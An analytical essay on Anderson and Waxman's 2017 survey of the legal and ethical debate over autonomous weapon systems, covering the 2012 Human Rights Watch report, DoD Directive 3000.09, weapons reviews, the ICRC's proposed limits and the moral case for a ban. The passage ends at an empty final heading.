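# Anderson and Waxman on autonomous weapons: their 2017 survey of the legal and ethical debate

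## How the dispute over autonomous weapons began, 2012 to 2016

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), chapter 45 of the *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology*, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman survey the legal and moral dispute over these weapons. Anderson is a law professor at American University in Washington, and Waxman is a law professor at Columbia University who had earlier held senior posts in the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. They conclude that neither law nor morality justifies a categorical ban on AWS, and that states should judge the systems case by case under the law that already governs weapons. When they announced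 the chapter in *A Primer on Debates over Law and Ethics of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), they acknowledged having a point of view but described the text as "not a brief for one side or the other".

They mean the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which regulates how the parties to a war fight, whichever of them started it. Part of it comes from treaties, such as the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols, and part from the settled practice of states. Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects (distinction). They may not launch attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality), and they must take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions in attack). Before fielding a new weapon, a state must also check whether and where it may lawfully use it (weapons review). Much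 of the dispute is about whether these rules are enough for weapons that pick their own targets.

### Two documents of November 2012

Anderson and Waxman date the public debate over autonomous weapons from two documents released in November 2012. On 19 November the international advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2012) released "Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots", a 50-page report produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, signed by Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the Directive the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons.

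The Directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is an instruction to the department's own staff. In it, the department assumes that the armed forces will keep automating their weapons and sets conditions for doing so. Designers must build systems that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though the department did not define "appropriate". Some uses need only the ordinary approvals for new weapons. These include non-lethal force against equipment, such as electronic jamming, and the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided that operators supervise the system and it does not select humans as targets. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any AWS outside these categories before formal development and again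 before fielding. The deputy secretary may waive most of these requirements for urgent military need, but never the legal review.

Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty banning the development, production, transfer and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies fielded them widely. It argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians, and that nobody would be properly accountable for the harm they did. An international coalition took up the demand. In their chapter, Anderson and Waxman describe the release of the Human Rights Watch report as coordinated with the coalition's launch, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Consensus*, dates its launch to 23 April 2013, five months after the report. Supporters of a ban saw the Directive as a kind of response. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been seeking a treaty for some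 years. Writing for the committee in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) thought the Directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of a ban.

Anderson and Waxman compare the exchange between the Defense Department and Human Rights Watch to "ships passing in the night". The Defense Department was working on the engineering problem of how to test, supervise and approve systems that its contractors were building or might soon propose, so that they would rarely hit unintended targets. Human Rights Watch was predicting what machines could and could not do decades later. The two naturally wanted different rules because they were worried about different problems in different periods.

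The contrast is fair, but a little too neat. The department was also planning for the future when it required approval before development begins, and Human Rights Watch made its forecast to support action it wanted governments to take immediately. Anderson and Waxman also state their opponents' claim more strongly than the passage they quote from the report. They say the report "asserts flatly" that AWS will never be able to comply with the law, however advanced the technology. The quoted passage begins with an "initial evaluation" that these robots "would appear to be incapable" of following key principles, and only then states categorically that they "would be unable" to.

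### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In the Directive's glossary, the Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after activation. The definition expressly includes "human-supervised" weapons, which operators can watch and override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank potential targets and time the shot.

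Human Rights Watch classified weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts without command or supervision. Anderson and Waxman report that the definition of a "fully autonomous weapon" covers weapons whose operator is out of the loop, as well as those whose operator is nominally on the loop but has too little means of supervision to override them in practice.

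Anderson and Waxman think both definitions rest on one idea, that autonomy depends on whether the operator can realistically override the machine. This describes Human Rights Watch's test well but fits the Directive badly, because the Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous even when the operator has a working veto. If a ship's missile defence system has an attentive operator with enough time to stop it, the Pentagon still counts it as an AWS, but Human Rights Watch does not consider it a fully autonomous weapon. People who agree on every fact about the system could therefore disagree about whether a ban would cover it.

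The verb "select" is also ambiguous. An antipersonnel landmine explodes under pressure or movement with no operator present, so on a loose reading it selects its victim. Anderson and Waxman exclude mines because they take "select" to mean "selection among" targets, a choice that the machine computes. The Department of Defense also excluded mines, by listing them among the weapons that the Directive does not cover. The reading has some political importance because the ban campaign took the landmine campaign of the 1990s as its model. Article 36, a British disarmament group, had argued in March 2012 that mines and autonomous weapons share the same fault, an automated violent response to a signal. Anyone who accepts that argument will care less about the difference between triggering and selecting. Anderson and Waxman (2012) quoted the argument in a footnote to *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*.

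Their larger complaint is that such definitions treat every weapon as either autonomous or not. Engineers automate one function at a time, both on the weapon and on the aircraft or vehicle that carries it, and how autonomous the result is depends on the operator as well as the machine. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Anderson and Waxman note that if operators lack the time, training or independent information to question the machine, a weapon that everyone believes to be supervised may in effect be autonomous, even though nobody has changed its software.

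Anderson and Waxman illustrate the continuum with a series of steps. In the simplest, the machine looks for the signatures of certain enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. With more automation, the machine initiates the attack and the operator decides only whether to veto it. At the next step it selects and engages targets alone, but is programmed to wait for human authorisation if it identifies civilians. A more sophisticated version would estimate the collateral damage and hold fire above a set level, though they are unsure whether this is science fiction. Eventually the human role after activation becomes "vanishingly small". A shorter version of the series in their 2012 paper began with small armed robots scouting for peacekeepers under threat from snipers in a city. In that paper they also said armies might move along the continuum because an enemy can jam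 or hack the link between robot and operator, and one remedy is to cut the link and let the robot run on its own programming.

The Directive classifies a weapon that alerts its operator and waits as semi-autonomous, and one that attacks unless the operator objects as autonomous. The department therefore set the threshold for its own approvals early on the continuum of autonomy. Anderson and Waxman concede in the Hoover paper that full autonomy is easy to define in the abstract, but they expect difficulty in particular cases, when someone has to decide whether the operator's role is robust enough.

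### Existing systems and the argument from speed

Anderson and Waxman cite the American Patriot and Aegis anti-missile systems and Israel's Iron Dome as weapons already well along this continuum. Operators activate and monitor these systems and can override them. Armies and navies generally use such weapons defensively, against other machines, and in places such as the open sea where civilians face little risk. At the time, no weapon could assess for itself whether someone was a civilian or estimate civilian harm, and research on such weapons remained theoretical.

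Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave a slightly more troubling list in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). It included Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar emitters and destroys them, and the Samsung guard robots in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which humans operated at the time but which had an "automatic mode".

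Even established systems show why the operator matters as much as the machine. Aegis can act without human intervention in its most automated "casualty" mode, but people were in control throughout the disaster that Anderson and Waxman recall in their 2012 paper. On their account, Aegis misidentified an Iranian airliner, and the crew trusted the machine and shot the aircraft down. (They place this in the early 1980s; it happened in 1988.)

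The military reason for greater autonomy is mainly speed. Other things being equal, the faster system wins an engagement, and a machine can assess a threat and respond sooner than a person can. *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, a New Republic article by Anderson and Waxman, gives the plainest example: without automated defences, a ship would be helpless against a swarm of small missiles. The chapter adds a humanitarian reason, which is that a shorter interval between identifying a target and striking it leaves less chance that the target has moved or that civilians have come near.

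Anderson and Waxman's example is Libya in 2011. NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow and had too little time over the area to hit highly mobile vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians. NATO therefore asked the United States for surveillance drones and later for armed ones. The case shows that commanders value a shorter targeting process, but it is weak evidence for autonomy, because the armed drones were Predators, and people flew them and fired their weapons by remote control. The drones gave NATO a better view for longer. Anderson and Waxman expect full autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future, except where a special need justifies the expense.

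### From "robot soldiers" to the case against a ban

Anderson and Waxman had formed their position before either of the November documents appeared. The draft of their robot soldiers paper is dated 5 April 2012. They argue that lethal autonomous machines will inevitably reach the battlefield, but in small steps, because better sensors and computing make them possible while faster combat and the wish to protect soldiers and civilians create demand. They conclude that a treaty banning them would be unworkable and that the United States should instead develop standards for its own weapons and persuade others to share them. They reject the advice to wait and see, because a design is hard to change once money has been spent on it. They also worry that an adversary, perhaps China or Russia, could sell a weapon that shoots at anything firing and ignores bystanders, which would be much easier to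 build than a lawful one.

The Hoover paper of 2013 updates this argument to answer "Losing Humanity", and its subtitle, "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can", states the conclusion. Anderson and Waxman argue that many states may endorse a ban, but it will do little to restrain those most likely to build the weapons, and some American allies would rather see the United States move faster. They also return to the continuum of autonomy, arguing that if the human role recedes gradually, states will never agree on which weapons they have prohibited. Even if states did agree, some would cheat, and the technology's civilian uses would make cheating easier. Lastly, a ban might do harm, because autonomous weapons could turn out to spare more civilians than the alternatives, and nobody will find out if states forbid even the research. In the New Republic article, they add that a ban on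 research would also stop law-abiding states from developing autonomous defences against states that ignored it.

The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons seems to be the most important practical objection to a ban. Reluctant powers and cheating are, as Anderson and Waxman say, problems for arms control treaties in general, and some of those treaties have worked. They grant that the prohibition of poison gas has held with "very considerable effectiveness", and they call the landmine treaty quite successful, if exceptional. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, they say the conventions on chemical and biological weapons work better than one on autonomous weapons would because everyone knows what the forbidden object is. If states could agree on an equally clear description of a forbidden autonomous weapon, much of the practical case against a ban would disappear. The humanitarian objection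 would remain, but it rests on a possibility, as they acknowledge.

Heyns was a more careful opponent of Anderson and Waxman. In his report of 9 April 2013 he asked states to impose national moratoria on certain activities involving "lethal autonomous robotics", and he proposed a high-level panel to work out an international policy. He shared many of their premises. He used the Pentagon's definition, described autonomy as a continuum, accepted that "bright lines are difficult to find", and cited their 2012 paper for the view that such weapons might make war more humane. But he drew the opposite lesson from gradual development. He observed that armies at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, but abandoned that limit once arming them offered an advantage. He warned that by the time people understand a technology's risks, vested interests may be too strong for anyone to control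 it. In his presentation to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, he called for a "collective pause". According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the presentation led to the first discussion of the subject by states in an international forum.

Anderson and Waxman replied in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published on the legal website Lawfare. They credited Heyns with presenting the other side better than most advocates of a ban, and agreed that the weapons need regulation. But they objected strongly to a leading role for the UN's human rights machinery, because they thought standards drawn from the law of armed conflict would carry more force with the states that develop the technology. They expected a moratorium to share many of a ban's difficulties, with states struggling to say in practice which weapons it covered, those with the least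 at stake joining first, and the most worrying actors defecting. They did not repeat the argument that a ban permanently forfeits humanitarian gains. That argument is harder to make against a moratorium, which states can lift when the evidence changes.

The chapter's account of the debate was well over a year old when it appeared in print in July 2017. Anderson and Waxman said when they released it that they had written most of it in 2015 and that it was current only to early 2016. The web sources in its bibliography carry the access date 17 November 2015, and the text calls Carter "today Secretary of Defense", an office he left in January 2017. The chapter mentions the 2014 and 2015 expert meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states took up the subject, but not the meeting of April 2016. When Anderson and Waxman write that a weapon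 does not exist "today", or that a treaty's prospects are unclear "at this writing", they mean about November 2015.

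## What the 2017 chapter says existing law requires

The law of armed conflict applies to all weapons, including those that nobody has invented yet. A few kinds, such as chemical weapons, also have their own treaties, but these are exceptions. Anderson and Waxman think much of the public debate starts from a mistake, because many people seem to believe that no international law yet governs autonomous weapons, or that the existing law is too weak to do so, and conclude that states must write new law.

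The legal argument depends on distinguishing the rules that determine whether a weapon is lawful at all from those that determine whether a particular use of it is lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) illustrate the difference in *Out of the Loop*, an article that Anderson and Waxman largely follow. A rifle is lawful, although a soldier may use it unlawfully to shoot a prisoner. A biological weapon is unlawful even if an army uses it only against enemy troops. In a separate reply to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt (2013) complained that confusion between the two sets of rules had plagued earlier disputes, notably the one over armed Predator drones.

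### Weapons that are unlawful in themselves

The first rule prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military target. Lawyers judge a weapon by its normal or intended uses, because nearly every weapon would fail if the mere possibility of misuse were enough. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Launching them at cities was unlawful because they were too inaccurate to reliably hit a military target there. But Iraq could also have used them against troops in open desert, so the missile itself was lawful. By the same reasoning, a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may still be a lawful weapon, because some battlefields contain no civilians.

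The law also prohibits weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering. This rule protects only combatants, and it too sets a high bar for banning a weapon, because the law already permits a great deal of violence against them. The usual example is a shell filled with glass shards that do not show up on an X-ray of the wound. Autonomy does not affect this rule, which concerns what the munition does to the body and not how the weapon selects its target. If an autonomous aircraft dropped such shells, the shells would make the combination unlawful.

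The third rule concerns weapons whose harmful effects nobody can control. A biological agent is again the standard case, because it may spread anywhere once released. Some critics might call an autonomous weapon uncontrollable too, especially if it runs on probabilistic software whose choices nobody can fully predict. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the fuller version of the chapter's legal argument, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) reply that the rule covers weapons with uncontrollable effects, not weapons that are themselves uncontrolled. This distinction works well for a weapon that can strike only within a small, known area, but it is less convincing for one that searches a wide area for hours, because the weapon's effects include where it strikes and therefore whom it harms.

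Schmitt and Thurnher think an autonomous weapon is very unlikely to be unlawful in itself. Anderson and Waxman agree that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, but acknowledge that other experts disagree.

It may be a little easier for a weapon to be unlawful in itself than this suggests. Schmitt and Thurnher first say that a weapon fails the first rule only if an army could never use it without excessive risk to civilians, but they later add "given its intended use". Under that version, an anti-personnel weapon intended for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, even though it would endanger no civilian in a desert. Schmitt and Thurnher also require that operators be able to confine a weapon meant for empty areas to those areas, and arguably to a limited period, since few places stay empty. Anderson and Waxman also use the intended-use test,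 but their chapter does not mention that it would make some designs unlawful in themselves.

### The rules on use

Each use of a lawful weapon must still satisfy the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires reasonable judgement in the circumstances, and how well a machine can support that judgement depends on its sensors, its software and where it is used. Proportionality is harder to program. Anderson and colleagues say that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is like comparing apples and oranges, and there is no accepted formula for doing it. Some military lawyers reason from past cases. American forces have software that estimates the civilian harm a munition is likely to cause, but a person has to decide whether that harm is excessive. Anderson and colleagues add that many military lawyers doubt that human soldiers can truly apply the test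 either.

Commanders have reasonable discretion in taking precautions, and their decisions must be judged by the information available at the time. Commanders and planners take most precautions before an attack, when they choose the weapons and write the rules of engagement. Anderson and colleagues suspect that precautions might eventually be the hardest rule for a machine acting alone among civilians, because it would have to notice that conditions had changed and break off the attack. In 2014 they thought such independence was far off, "if not entirely fanciful".

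Anderson and Waxman's argument centres on the commander, who must consider before launching any weapon whether civilians are likely to be present, what the attack should achieve, and what the weapon can and cannot do. They conclude that people will often complete much of the legal analysis before the machine starts to act. The machine therefore need not be able to apply the law by itself, as long as the commander's decision and the machine's behaviour together comply with it. This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon is illegal because its software cannot weigh proportionality.

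### One weapon in three settings

Anderson and Waxman mention ship missile defence, tank warfare in uninhabited desert and fighting in cities. One way to compare these settings is to imagine a weapon that recognises missiles and armoured vehicles by their shape, heat and speed but cannot recognise a civilian.

On a warship in the open ocean, the captain sets the weapon to destroy fast objects heading for the ship. Distinction is easy because almost nothing else there resembles a missile, and there is little harm to weigh because no civilians are nearby. The captain's main precaution is to check that the sea and air are empty. The air was not empty in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Schmitt and Thurnher say the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. They blame the machine less than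 Anderson and Waxman did in 2012.

A commander may release the same weapon against a tank formation in an empty desert. That decision depends on good reconnaissance and on keeping the weapon inside a fixed area for a fixed time. If the battle moves towards a road with civilian traffic, the earlier judgement no longer holds.

On a city street, the weapon may correctly identify a tank but not detect a family sheltering behind it. It cannot estimate the harm to them, and a commander who launched it some time earlier may not be able to either. Using it there would very probably be unlawful, even though its hardware and software are the same as in the ship example.

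Anderson and Waxman suggest that armies could still use a machine with a limited ability to apply the law by programming it with rules stricter than the law requires. For example, it might hold fire whenever it detects a civilian, so that it never has to weigh proportionality. The hypothetical weapon would need a new sensor to do this.

Some invented figures show the possible benefit of the hold-fire rule. Suppose the sensor misses each civilian 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. If the weapon judges ten civilians one by one, the chance that it recognises all ten is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so about 18% of the time it wrongly clears at least one of them for attack. Under the hold-fire rule, recognising any one civilian stops the weapon, so it fires wrongly only if it misses every civilian present. The chance of that is 0.04% with two civilians and practically zero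 with ten. With only one civilian it is still 2%, so the rule gives no benefit.

The earlier figure depends mostly on the assumption that the system's errors about different people are independent. But smoke may hide everybody on the street at once. If fighters disguise themselves as farmers, and programmers respond by telling the system to ignore farm clothes, it may misjudge every real farmer in the same way. If half of the 2% error comes from moments when smoke blinds the sensor completely, the chance of a wrongful attack with two civilians present is about 1%, or 25 times the earlier figure, and adding more civilians hardly reduces it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, lists darkness, weather and enemy deception among the conditions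 that users must understand before relying on a sensor.

The rule could also make the weapon useless in a city, where some civilian is nearly always in view. An enemy who knew the setting could disable the weapon by keeping civilians close, which would put those civilians in more danger. False alarms could also stop it. If the sensor mistook each soldier for a civilian 5% of the time, again independently, a group of twenty soldiers would stop the weapon about 64% of the time with no civilian there. So the setting is probably most useful in places almost empty of civilians, as a safeguard against the occasional passer-by.

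### Weapons reviews

States should discover most of these limits before a weapon reaches their troops. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both have long run similar reviews. In the chapter, Anderson and Waxman present reviews simply as a requirement of the law of armed conflict. Anderson and colleagues are more careful in the 2014 article. They report that scholars widely regard this duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty, but that neither the United States nor Israel appears to have taken an official position on the customary status of every part of Article 36.

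Anderson and Waxman, speaking for military lawyers who share their view, ask how the present system of reviews has failed. They concede that lawyers will have to get involved earlier, at the design stage, and that highly automated systems may need new, very detailed software tests. Anderson and colleagues want legal requirements turned into engineering standards that are "testable, quantifiable, measurable, and reasonable", a phrase from a Pentagon advisory board.

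The question is reasonable, but the lack of a known failure proves little. Anderson and colleagues expect many details of national rules on these weapons to remain secret, so outsiders might never hear that a review had gone wrong. More fundamentally, most states may not hold formal reviews at all. In December 2017, five months after the chapter appeared, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2017), wrote that "only a very limited number of states" were known to have a formal mechanism. SIPRI described the procedures of nine: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six other European countries. That list is incomplete, since it omits Israel, but more than 170 states have joined the protocol. The chapter's phrase "a robust legal process" therefore describes a few countries better than the world as a whole. Anderson and colleagues could fairly reply that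 the remedy is more reviews, and they did suggest that an eventual international instrument should confirm the duty to hold them.

Software that changes after approval is harder to review. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again whenever a change, including one produced by machine learning, affects how it selects or attacks targets. This is possible for ordinary updates but requires many trials. To be 95% confident that a sensor misses fewer than 2% of civilians, testers need about 150 independent trials without a miss. For a failure rate below 0.04%, they need about 7,500. They may have to start again after each update that alters target recognition. If the weapon continues to learn during the attack, nobody can test in advance the version that will fire.

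Anderson and colleagues admit that people may be unable to predict or reconstruct the decisions of such systems, but they do not think this fundamentally changes the legal position. Soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they do not understand, and they need only a general grasp of its capabilities and limits. This answers the complaint that the software is opaque, but not the complaint that it changes. Soldiers trust equipment they do not understand when someone has tested it and it still behaves as it did in the tests. The obvious solution is to stop the learning before the review and keep the software fixed in the field.

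The ICRC sometimes overstates the point in the other direction. Its legal analysis mainly concerns systems whose functioning can change after activation, but its list of weapons likely to be unpredictable includes those that "incorporate machine learning" without this qualification. Testers can measure the error rate of a system that finished learning in the laboratory, even if they cannot explain each decision.

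### The Red Cross's case for new rules

The ICRC accepts much of Anderson and Waxman's reasoning. It agrees that existing law governs autonomous weapons and that their legality depends on context, and it says in its advocacy material that the aim is not to ban them all. It says armed forces typically use such weapons only against targets like missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and under human supervision. But it sees armed forces loosening these limits, and it thinks a commander's judgement before launch can ensure compliance with the law only if strict rules limit what the weapon may do afterwards.

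Unlike a soldier firing a rifle, someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. The ICRC therefore treats activation as the start of the attack, and says the user must be able to judge then that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The user can realistically do this only if the legal status of the targets is unlikely to change in the meantime. A tank is a military objective by nature and will probably remain one, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers is one only because of its present use, and the soldiers may have left by the time the weapon finds it.

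A person's status can change within seconds. Attackers must spare soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but the ICRC notes that there is no single agreed sign of surrender. A white flag means surrender to some states and a request to talk to others. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. Anderson and Waxman's hold-fire setting would not help, because a surrendering soldier is not a civilian.

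The ICRC concludes from this that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. It says all others should attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on time, area and number of strikes. As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off; otherwise it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

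The draft that states were considering in the summer of 2026 lacked two of these rules, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supplied wording for them. One would restrict the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The other would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the language of the landmine ban. The ICRC regards that ban as a direct precedent because, unlike Anderson and Waxman, it counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

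Anderson and Waxman's reasoning offers a partial answer to this. They say that proposals for a ban, or for much stricter limits, create new law, and the ICRC acknowledges that its specific rules would be additional to existing law. The ICRC also says that a rigorous weapons review should already produce many of the same limits, which suggests that a treaty would partly restate what careful states must do anyway. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the present rules imply, and that a treaty would settle the matter for users and developers. A proposal is not mistaken merely because it is new law, and the ICRC adds that states have often restricted weapons that the general law did not completely prohibit.

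The proposed restriction to military objectives by nature would forbid autonomous weapons to make some attacks that existing law allows, such as one on a civilian lorry carrying ammunition through an empty desert. If no civilians are present, forbidding that attack brings little humanitarian gain. The ICRC could answer that the lorry may have a civilian driver, or may have delivered the ammunition before the weapon finds it. How often either would happen is an empirical question, and a limit on time and place seems to suit it better than a rule about the type of target.

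The best reply available to Anderson and Waxman on attacks against people is Schmitt and Thurnher's principle that the law may not set a higher standard for autonomous weapons than for human-operated ones. Pilots routinely fire at targets beyond visual range, and nobody seriously claims that their missiles are unlawful in themselves. Pilots can also misidentify targets they see. In 1994, American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two American Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

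This shows that a weapon is not unlawful merely because it cannot recognise surrender. It is less reassuring about a weapon that hunts individual soldiers for hours. A pilot or gunner decides to attack a particular target based on what is known at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon may reach its target long after anyone last considered the situation. Reviewers applying Anderson and Waxman's method could reject such a weapon or permit its use only for very short periods. But each state would decide for itself, and only if it held reviews.

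## The case for a ban, the chapter's answers and the replies

Supporters of a pre-emptive ban do not think better weapons reviews would meet their objections. In the chapter, Anderson and Waxman answer three of these objections: that only a moral agent may decide to kill, that machines will never be able to comply with the law, and that nobody would be accountable for the machines' actions. Campaigners had already replied to much of what they say. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) rebuts 12 claims by critics, and its *Making the Case* (2016) rebuts 16. The 2016 report quotes passages from the Hoover paper that reappear in the chapter almost word for word. The report came out seven months before the chapter, but after Anderson and Waxman had stopped updating their text, so the chapter does not answer it.

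### Whether only a person may decide to kill

Anderson and Waxman credit the ethicist Wendell Wallach with the fullest version of the moral argument. Wallach holds that only beings with a conscience and a capacity for moral judgement should decide to kill in war. A machine has neither, he argues, however sophisticated its program, so letting it choose whom to kill would be inherently wrong. Peter Asaro, whose 2012 article the chapter lists but does not discuss, argues from duty. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, he says a human must keep the authority to begin using lethal force and must make "a considered and informed decision before taking human lives".

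Wallach's objection applies even when a machine correctly identifies an enemy soldier whom the law permits it to attack, because no person has considered whether to kill that soldier. In her 2023 essay *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, compares such killing to the mechanised slaughter of cattle, where no one exercises conscience over the killing once people have decided that a group of animals will die. She thinks even a badly impaired person who decides to kill shows the victim more respect than a machine could, because a machine can only imitate compassion.

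Anderson and Waxman find this argument hard to answer because it is deontological. It rests on a duty rather than on consequences, and people either accept the duty or they don't. They grant that there is "something of genuine moral concern" in letting a machine decide to take a life. But they think dignity has to give way at some point if the machine kills fewer people and does less collateral damage. They also expect attitudes to change as driverless cars and robot surgeons prove safer than people. A public used to such machines might even think it wrong to keep autonomous machines off the battlefield.

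This answer weighs against the principle without refuting it. If human-operated weapons would kill 100 civilians in some campaign and autonomous ones 95, a person who gives dignity some weight could reasonably prefer the human-operated weapons. If autonomous weapons would kill only 10, that preference would be much harder to defend. Anderson and Waxman imagine machines that do a "vastly better job", which is the easy case, and do not say how large the gain must be. Someone who holds the principle absolutely will reject autonomous weapons however many lives they would save. That position has a precedent in law, since the international prohibition of torture has no exception for cases in which torture would save lives.

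The comparison with cars and surgery is also weaker than it looks. Killing an enemy soldier can be an autonomous weapon's task, whereas a driverless car that kills somebody has failed at its task. A person could accept driverless cars and still object to a computer that passed death sentences, even if it condemned fewer innocent people than juries do.

If dignity requires someone to think about each victim, however, much ordinary warfare violates the principle. Artillery crews lawfully shell enemy positions without seeing the individual soldiers in them. If dignity requires only that a person decide to attack a particular group at a particular time and place, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon against a known formation for ten minutes may satisfy the principle. Human Rights Watch insists that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. That seems right for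 a weapon that searches for hours, but less clearly right for one released for ten minutes. The principle also gives little reason to object to a system that shoots down missiles. It is strongest against weapons that search for people, a smaller class than the campaign wanted to ban.

Human Rights Watch tries to give the moral objection legal force through the Martens Clause. Under this provision, which appears in Additional Protocol I, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. As evidence of public conscience, Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey in which 56% of 1,002 respondents opposed the weapons, and a 2013 American survey in which 68% of those with a view did. The first survey covered 54 countries, with an average of fewer than 19 respondents in each, so it is weak evidence of world opinion. Critics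 reply that the clause only fills gaps in the law and that few gaps exist. Anderson and Waxman do not discuss the clause in the chapter, but if they are right that existing law already covers these weapons, it adds little. In August 2018, Human Rights Watch made the clause the basis of a whole case for a ban in a 46-page report, which its *Reviewing the Record* (2019) summarises.

### Whether machines could ever comply with the law

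The second argument predicts that autonomous weapons will be unable to make the judgments that distinction and proportionality require. According to Human Rights Watch, telling a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier takes more than good sensors, because someone has to read intentions from tone of voice, facial expression or posture. The usual test of proportionality is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, and no programmer can foresee every situation in which a weapon might have to apply it.

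Anderson and Waxman call the prediction that machines will never manage this "radical scepticism", and note that research on machine decision-making is only a couple of decades old. They say the sceptics believe no weapon could ever pass an "ethical Turing Test", in which an observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell the machine from the human. They follow the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who told a 2014 conference at the University of Pennsylvania that machine compliance was a "testable hypothesis", neither certain nor impossible. Arkin had earlier proposed an "ethical governor", software to automate moral decisions when a weapon selects a target and fires.

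Anderson and Waxman are surely right about the word "never". Software has become far better at interpreting speech, faces and images since they wrote, though that doesn't show it can do so through smoke and against an enemy trying to deceive it. But by 2016 Human Rights Watch had mostly stopped saying "never". It wrote that the weapons would "likely be unable to comply reliably" and that nobody should assume a solution would be found. That claim is about what to do while the answer is unknown, so it needs a different reply.

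One possible reply is that machines do not feel fear, anger or a desire for revenge. Anderson and Waxman argue that the purpose of the law is to protect people in war, and that human moral psychology, like technology, is only a means to that end. Human Rights Watch answers that emotion also restrains soldiers. It cites S.L.A. Marshall's finding that only 15 to 20% of American troops in the Second World War usually fired at the enemy, a figure that historians have long disputed. Its better example is a ruler who orders troops to fire on their own people. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, but a machine would obey them even if it had passed every test of accuracy, so measuring its error rate would not reveal the danger.

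O'Connell extends the doubt to the law on starting wars. The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. If an autonomous weapon attacked something outside an existing conflict, it might begin an unlawful war, and O'Connell says how well the weapon spared civilians would then be irrelevant. Anderson and Waxman keep to the law of armed conflict and do not consider this. But O'Connell assumes a weapon that can learn to exceed the limits in its original programming. The danger is much smaller if the weapon's software is fixed and it cannot leave a set area.

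Anderson and Waxman's argument does not require machines to master the whole law, since armies could confine the less capable ones to deserts or the open sea. Human Rights Watch replies with the history of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Defenders of these weapons also used to describe a lawful attack on a military target in an empty desert, yet armies used them widely in populated places, including Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This precedent is serious because limits that exist only in a commander's orders tend to weaken when the fighting moves into a town. Limits built into the weapon, such as a fixed area and a shut-off time, should last longer, although the army that installs them can also remove them.

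### The burden of proof and the missing evidence

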